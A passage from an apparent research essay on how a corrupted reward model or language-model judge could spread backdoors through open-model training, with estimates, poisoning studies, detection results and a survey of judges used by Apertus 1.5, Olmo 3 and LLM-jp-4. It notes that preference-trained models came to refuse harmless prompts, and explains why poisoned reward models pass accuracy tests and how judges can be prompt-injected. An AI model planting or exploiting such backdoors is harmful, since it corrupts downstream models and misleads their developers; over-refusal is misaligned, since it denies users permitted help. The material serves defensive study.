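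The least certain input is the number of projects that use the corrupted checkpoint. Among the documented links, no checkpoint has more than two outside users. The first case gives 0.27 affected models for two projects and 135 for 1,000. Download counts don't provide a reliable number of projects because automated jobs inflate them.

The actual number of affected models could also be far from the average of 13.5. All of the projects use the same corrupted scores, so whether a policy changes may depend mostly on the corruption's design. If the corruption had a 30% chance of working on every policy and a 70% chance of working on none, the average would still be 13.5, but the likely outcomes would be about 45 affected models or zero. The projects could also learn of the corruption together, since one team's public warning could alert all the others.

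### One step further, through derivative reward models

Developers also build new reward models from old ones, and each of these has users of its own. This adds a term to the estimate:

$$E_{\text{total}} = E + \sum_j h_j E_j$$

Here $h_j$ is the chance that derivative $j$ inherits the corruption, and $E_j$ is the expected number of affected chat models among its users if it does. The next table uses the first case's rate of 0.135 affected models per project. Its inputs are again illustrative.

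| How the derivative was made | Projects using it | Chance of inheriting the corruption | Affected chat models added |
|---|---|---|---|
| New output layers on the frozen network | 40 | 50% | 2.7 |
| Further fine-tuning of all the weights | 40 | 30% | 1.6 |
| New model trained on the old one's labels | 100 | 10% | 1.4 |

Together they would raise the total from 13.5 to about 19. Derivatives matter relatively more in the replaced-file case, because a derivative built on the corrupted version during the two weeks stays corrupted after the hub's original is restored. If each derivative has a 4% chance of this, the expected total rises from 0.3 to about 0.5.

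Little direct evidence shows how often corruption is inherited. Results on chat models suggest that it can survive fine-tuning, but reward models output scores, so the same may not hold for them. A frozen network does at least give an attacker a known target. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes attacks on reward models for image generators. The attacks exploit the public image encoders that the reward models keep frozen, using preference pairs that look harmless to annotators.

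Merging a backdoored model with another can dilute the backdoor only if the other model lacks it, and the evidence on how well this works is mixed. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in language models trained to grade answers. Poisoning 1% of the training data tripled the score the attacker's answers received, and merging cut the attack's success to nearly 0%. For chat models, Dutta and colleagues found that merging reduced success only from 79.5% to 53.7%.

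Preference labels can carry a trait even when nothing in the text reveals it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) builds on a method that selects preference pairs to convey a hidden trait that the pairs seem unrelated to. Training on the selected pairs with DPO increased the trait in the models tested, including four unrelated to the model used for the selection. The researchers chose these pairs deliberately, so ordinary filtering may not have the same effect. But a corrupted reward model used as a filter could select similar pairs, and a person reading the resulting dataset might see nothing wrong.

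### Would anyone notice?

Many developers would have no quick way to tell whether a warning applied to them, since the hub has no field for the reward model behind a chat model or dataset. Testing can also hide the problem, because the planted behaviour will look like an improvement if a team evaluates its policy with the same reward model used to train it. A clean reward model is a better but imperfect check. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used one to rerank a poisoned policy's answers, it rarely picked those that mentioned the target until most of the answers did.

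#### Checks before use

An ordinary accuracy test is unlikely to reveal a corrupted reward model. The poisoned models in these experiments scored about as well as the clean ones:

| Experiment | Clean reward model | Poisoned reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, film reviews | 92.7% | 92.5% |
| Rando and Tramèr, 7B, 5% poisoned | 73.1% | 74.4% |
| Wang and colleagues, RankPoison | 69.9% | 69.0% |
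| Baumgärtner and colleagues, assistant answers | 71.8% | 71.8% |

*The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023) also describes backdoored reward models as hard to detect, because they still score clean inputs correctly. A larger benchmark would help only if it contained the trigger. A word that occurs in one prompt in 10,000 has a 26% chance of appearing in RewardBench's 2,985 prompts. If the trigger did appear, it would probably add a single error to the 150 or so that a reward model with 95% accuracy makes anyway.

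A tester could look for constant preferences by scoring pairs of answers that differ only in one detail, such as the brand they recommend. In *Best-of-Venom*, the poisoned reward model for assistant answers scored the attacker's text higher than the original good answer 88% of the time, compared with 22% for a clean model. But the tester would have to guess the right brand and know what result to expect from a clean model. On the study's other dataset, even the clean model scored the attacker's text higher 65% of the time.

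None of these studies measured how often a check before use catches a corrupted reward model. The detection results they do report are for poisoned data or chat models:

- Lai and colleagues had a language model audit a 1% sample of training transcripts. It flagged 22, and only one really contained the planted behaviour, a precision of 4.5%. A standard safety classifier flagged 13 of 409 transcripts, none of them correctly.
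- Dutta and colleagues tried five defences besides merging on a chat model, and the attack's success fell from 79.5% to between 69.7% and 76.4%. GPT-5.2 was better at finding poisoned examples when they told it what kind of trigger to look for.
- Wang and colleagues removed the 5% of training pairs with the highest loss. The RankPoison policy's answers were then longer than the clean model's on 65% of prompts instead of 73%, but the share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%.
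- *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* has a more promising result. Its method recovered descriptions of the hidden trait from the preference data alone.

Rando and Tramèr released their poisoned reward models as a benchmark, so researchers could measure detection rates for reward models directly. A useful test would be to mix the poisoned models with clean ones and ask an auditor who doesn't know the trigger to tell them apart.

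#### Known cases

None of these studies reports a deliberately corrupted reward model outside an experiment. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) lists real supply-chain incidents, but they involve software, such as a compromised PyTorch dependency in 2022 that could steal users' login keys. The lack of reports is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since hub scanners don't check for altered scores.

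Accidental faults in reward signals have affected models released to the public. Lai and colleagues cite the "goblin" episode, which OpenAI described in April 2026. The company traced odd behaviour in a deployed model to a reward signal used in training. The problem had gone unnoticed until a leaked system prompt drew public attention to it. OpenAI could look for the cause within its own training process, but a team that had downloaded a reward model, or only a dataset labelled by one, would find it harder to trace.

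## Are verifiable rewards and language-model judges replacing shared reward models?

Since 2024, developers of open models have moved much of their training away from scalar reward models. Automatic checks now supply the reward for mathematics, code and other tasks with a testable result. Open-ended chat has no such test, so many developers use another public model as the judge and still depend on a downloaded checkpoint.

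### How each method produces a reward

A verifiable reward comes from a program that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, runs code against tests, or counts the words in an answer with a length limit. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. It measures only what the program checks, so a bad poem can pass if the program checks only that it has fourteen lines.

A language-model judge needs no special training. The developer gives a general chat model the prompt, an answer and written instructions, such as "rate helpfulness from 1 to 5". The judge can grade almost any text, and the developer can change the standard by rewriting the instructions, whereas a scalar reward model would need new preference pairs and retraining. But short instructions leave much of the standard unspecified, so the judge's own preferences affect the score.

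A written rubric breaks the judgement into smaller questions. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, had GPT-5 write weighted criteria for each prompt before training began. A judge then marked each criterion as met, partly met or not met, worth 1, 0.5 or 0 points. With weights $w_i$ and marks $v_i$, the score is

$$s_r = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

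Suppose three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1. An answer that meets the first, partly meets the second and fails the third scores $(3 + 1 + 0)/6 = 0.67$. Rubrics suit writing and advice, where people can name many of the features of a good answer, but separate marks can miss whether the answer works as a whole. Weng and colleagues therefore added the judge's overall mark, $s_g$, and the share of explicit constraints that the answer passed in automatic checks, $s_c$:

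$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2 + \alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the weight of the overall mark. The checks cover only surface requirements such as length, format and forbidden words.

Developers train a generative reward model specifically to judge. Like a scalar reward model, it learns from preference data, but it writes an assessment before scoring an answer or picking the better of two. It can cover the same open-ended tasks, but writing the assessment takes time. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists running times for 100 test prompts, from 26 seconds for one 7B model to 382 seconds for a 14B one.

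Two releases made verifiable rewards popular. In November 2024, Ai2's Tülu 3 ended its training with reinforcement learning on mathematics and precise instructions, using automatic checks as the reward. In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 showed that this kind of training could produce strong reasoning. Both projects still relied on judgements from models for general chat. GPT-4o rated the answers in Tülu 3's preference data, and DeepSeek used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

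### Apertus 1.5 replaces its reward model with a judge

The first Apertus models used a Skywork reward model for most of their preference training. For Apertus 1.5, released in October 2026, the developers switched to judges from Alibaba's Qwen family. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8B and a 70B model that both went through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and then DPO.

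The reinforcement learning stage used 349,300 prompts, including 100,000 in mathematics, 80,000 with checkable instructions and 37,200 in programming. The rest covered areas such as logic puzzles, images and tables. This stage improved open-ended chat only slightly. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the 8B model's win rate rose from 20.0% to 20.6% and the 70B model's from 22.6% to 25.9%.

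Preference training made a much larger difference. Ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, but online DPO creates them during training:

1. The policy writes 12 answers to each prompt for the 8B model, or eight for the 70B model.
2. The judge, Qwen3.6-27B, rates each answer for helpfulness.
3. The highest-rated answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-rated the rejected one.
4. DPO updates the policy, which then answers the next batch of prompts.

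The team took 242,688 prompts from Olmo 3's preference dataset and discarded its answers and labels. The judge then scored about 2.9 million new answers for the 8B model and 1.9 million for the 70B model.

Online DPO alone made the 70B model's answers short and brittle, so the team first trained it with ordinary DPO. They collected answers from 24 models and had a larger judge, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, rate them for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. This produced 245,898 pairs. After preference training, the AlpacaEval win rate reached 32.7% for the 8B model and 59.4% for the 70B model. Both models also became much more likely to refuse harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

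The judge helped even on tasks that a program can check. In a separate experiment, the team applied online DPO directly to the fine-tuned 8B model, with eight answers per prompt and no reinforcement learning. The table compares this approach with other training paths on two tests of following precise instructions.

| Training after supervised fine-tuning | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
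| Ordinary DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| Verifiable rewards | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| Verifiable rewards, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

Online DPO alone matched verifiable rewards on IFEval and came within two points on Multi-IF, although the judge never ran a constraint checker. Ordinary DPO helped much less, so training on fresh answers from the policy seems to matter as much as the judge.

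The 8B model had one more stage, in which Qwen3.6-27B read each answer alongside the Swiss AI Charter and wrote advice on how to follow the charter more closely. Training then moved the policy towards what it would have written with that advice in its prompt. When the 8B model criticized its own answers instead, it aligned better with the charter, with a win rate of 73.2% instead of 67.4%, but scored about 3% lower in mathematics, so the team kept Qwen as the critic. A team willing to accept the lower mathematics score would not need an outside model at this stage.

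To choose the online judge, the team compared three Qwen models on JudgeBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. Qwen3.6-27B matched or beat the much larger Qwen3-235B on all three, but it was not clearly better than Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model used for the first Apertus. The new judge scored 76.5 on RewardBench 2 and 83.3 on RM-Bench, while Weng and colleagues list leaderboard scores of 84.1 and 92.8 for the Skywork model. The judge did better on JudgeBench's knowledge questions, with 80.5% compared with the Skywork model's 74.7%.

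### Other open models

*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes two Japanese models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, that were trained without reinforcement learning. After supervised fine-tuning, each model wrote four answers to every prompt, and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored them. For most prompts the scale ran from 1 to 10, and the team paired the best answer with the worst if the best scored above 6 and the gap was at least 2. They dropped pairs in which one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. They used the remaining pairs for DPO, 154,561 for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger one.

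The same gpt-oss model had already written most of the reasoning and answers for supervised fine-tuning. It then rated these examples on five criteria, and the team kept only those with full marks on all five. A quirk of gpt-oss-120b could enter LLM-jp-4 through both the fine-tuning examples and the preference labels. A judge model is also less likely to give low scores to text with the same quirks as its own output.

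Licences partly explain the choice of judge. The project excludes models whose terms restrict the use of their outputs for training or the release of the resulting models. Its examples are OpenAI's proprietary models, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama. It also excludes datasets that any excluded model helped to build. ArmoRM and several of Skywork's reward models are built on Llama, so the rule would probably exclude them too. Qwen3-32B was allowed, and the project used it to grade 450,000 web documents for a filter on the pretraining data.

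For Olmo 3, released in November 2025, Ai2 extended reinforcement learning to general chat, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. NVIDIA, which had built several of the best-known scalar reward models, trained a generative reward model from Qwen3-235B and used it for Nemotron 3 Nano in December 2025. The table shows what scored open-ended answers in six open models.

| Model | Date | What scored open-ended answers | Type |
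|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Sep 2025 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B; Qwen3-32B for controversial prompts | Scalar reward model; judge |
| Olmo 3 | Nov 2025 | Qwen3-32B | Judge |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Dec 2025 | NVIDIA model built on Qwen3-235B | Generative reward model |
| LLM-jp-4 | 2026 | gpt-oss-120b | Judge |
| Rufus-Air | Sep 2026 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar reward model |
| Apertus 1.5 | Oct 2026 | Qwen3.6-27B; also Qwen3-235B for the 70B model | Judge |

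Five of the six used a judge or a generative reward model, and two used a scalar reward model, counting the first Apertus in both groups. The shift away from scalar reward models is fairly clear within the Apertus project, which changed methods between versions. It is less certain across the field, because these are a few unusually open teams and Amazon chose a scalar model as late as September 2026.

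### Scalar reward models are still competitive

One reason to keep a scalar reward model is that it scores an answer without writing anything, so it needs less compute than a language-model judge. During online DPO for the 8B Apertus model, the judge used eight of the 24 machines, or 32 graphics processors, in a run that took just under 12 hours.

Weng and colleagues compared the methods directly. They trained a 7B DeepSeek model several times with different rewards, keeping the prompts, settings and amount of training the same. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model did all the judging. IFEval tests how well models follow precise instructions, and WritingBench tests writing.

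| Reward | IFEval | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Judge's overall mark | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall mark | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall mark and automatic checks | 69.2 | 59.3 |

On writing, the Skywork model beat the judge's overall mark by 5.5 points and nearly matched the full combination. It failed on precise instructions, the same weakness that led Amazon to keep such prompts out of Rufus-Air's last training stage. These results support using automatic checks and rubrics for explicit requirements, and either a scalar model or a rubric for general quality.

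Public scalar and generative reward models usually differ in their training data as well as their design. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained both kinds on the same 40,500 human preferences from HelpSteer3, though the generative models also learned from the annotators' written explanations. They then used each reward model to train an 8B Llama policy. With 8B reward models and policies that reason before answering, the policy trained with the generative model scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 (35.8%, compared with 33.2% for the scalar model) but lower on WildBench (48.3, compared with 49.8).

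The generative models had done much better than the scalar ones on ranking tests. Wang and colleagues blame the way developers turn a comparison into a number. The reward is usually the probability that the model prefers an answer to a reference answer. After the model writes out its reasoning, that probability is often close to 0 or 1, so it is a poor measure of how much better one answer is.

Their alternative compares each answer with several fixed answers, called anchors, and counts the wins. With $n$ anchors $a_k$ and a scaling constant $c$, the reward for answer $y$ is

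$$r(x,y) = c \sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\,y \text{ beats } a_k\,]$$

This raised the scores to 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 58.1 on WildBench. It takes a lot of compute, since eight answers and eight anchors require 64 written comparisons per prompt, while a scalar model would score only the eight answers. The scalar model in the main comparison didn't use rewards based on rankings, so some of the gain may come from the ranking rather than the generative model.

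Results are similar for labelling DPO data. The rubric study by Xu and colleagues compares versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on labels from different sources, averaging two scores from Arena-Hard and two from AlpacaEval. The original model averaged 41.0. Training on a prompted judge's labels lowered this to 39.4, while training on ArmoRM's labels raised it to 43.2 and on Skywork's to 47.9. The highest average after a single round of DPO was 51.7, using labels from Rubric-ARM, a new generative system that writes a rubric and then judges the answers against it. Most of the other results come from earlier papers, so the training conditions may not match exactly.

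Rubric-ARM, a generative reward model from 2026, may still have learned some preferences from ArmoRM, an older reward model. Rubric-ARM's developers started from Qwen3-8B and warmed it up on examples derived from several preference datasets, including Skywork's. ArmoRM had labelled most of the pairs in Skywork's first dataset.

### Has the dependence fallen or moved?

Developers now depend less on reward models for tasks that a program can check, although *Backdoors in RLVR* shows that poisoned data can still plant a backdoor during this kind of training. For open-ended chat, they now mostly depend on general language models as judges instead, and a few of these models are used repeatedly.

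Four of the five projects in the table that used a judge or a generative reward model took it from the Qwen family or built it on a Qwen model. The fifth used gpt-oss-120b. The Herfindahl index by family is $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, equivalent to about 1.5 equally used suppliers, compared with 0.28 for the six outside links to reward models. Both samples are too small to establish that judging is more concentrated, but they give no sign that the switch has reduced dependence on a few model families.

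Counting individual checkpoints lowers the index to 0.28, with Qwen3-32B appearing twice and three other models once each, if Apertus 1.5 counts only for its online judge. Replacing one checkpoint would therefore affect fewer projects than a bias shared by the whole Qwen family. Rufus-Air adds to the reliance on Qwen but doesn't change this count. Its scalar reward model also started from a Qwen3 model, and Qwen3-32B judged its web-search answers.

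A corrupted judge would spread much as a corrupted reward model would, and would be just as hard to detect with an ordinary accuracy test. Online DPO with 12 answers also selects more strongly than the older recipes with five. If a feature appears in 10% of answers and always earns the top score, it would end up in 72% of the chosen answers with 12 to choose from, compared with 41% with five.

Judges differ from scalar reward models in ways that could weaken or strengthen a fault. Each team writes its own instructions, so two teams with the same judge may get different scores for the same answer. Liu and colleagues, for example, told gpt-oss-120b not to penalize differences in the length of LLM-jp-4's reasoning. But a judge can mistake text inside an answer for instructions (prompt injection), and a policy that stumbled on such text could earn high scores for it. General chat models also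 have far more users than reward models, so a serious fault in their conversation is more likely to be noticed, though ordinary conversation would not reveal how they grade other models' answers.

A general model used as a judge can also end up scoring its own answers. Twelve of the 24 models that wrote answers for the 70B Apertus model's fixed dataset were Qwen models, and together they supplied 76% of the chosen answers. The judge, Qwen3-235B, supplied 21.6% by itself. Xu and colleagues on the Apertus team acknowledge that they can't rule out self-preference. The Qwen models may simply have been better, since they included some of the largest models and the judge gave a different Qwen model a slightly higher average score than it gave itself. Rescoring the same answers with a judge from another family would help separate the two explanations.
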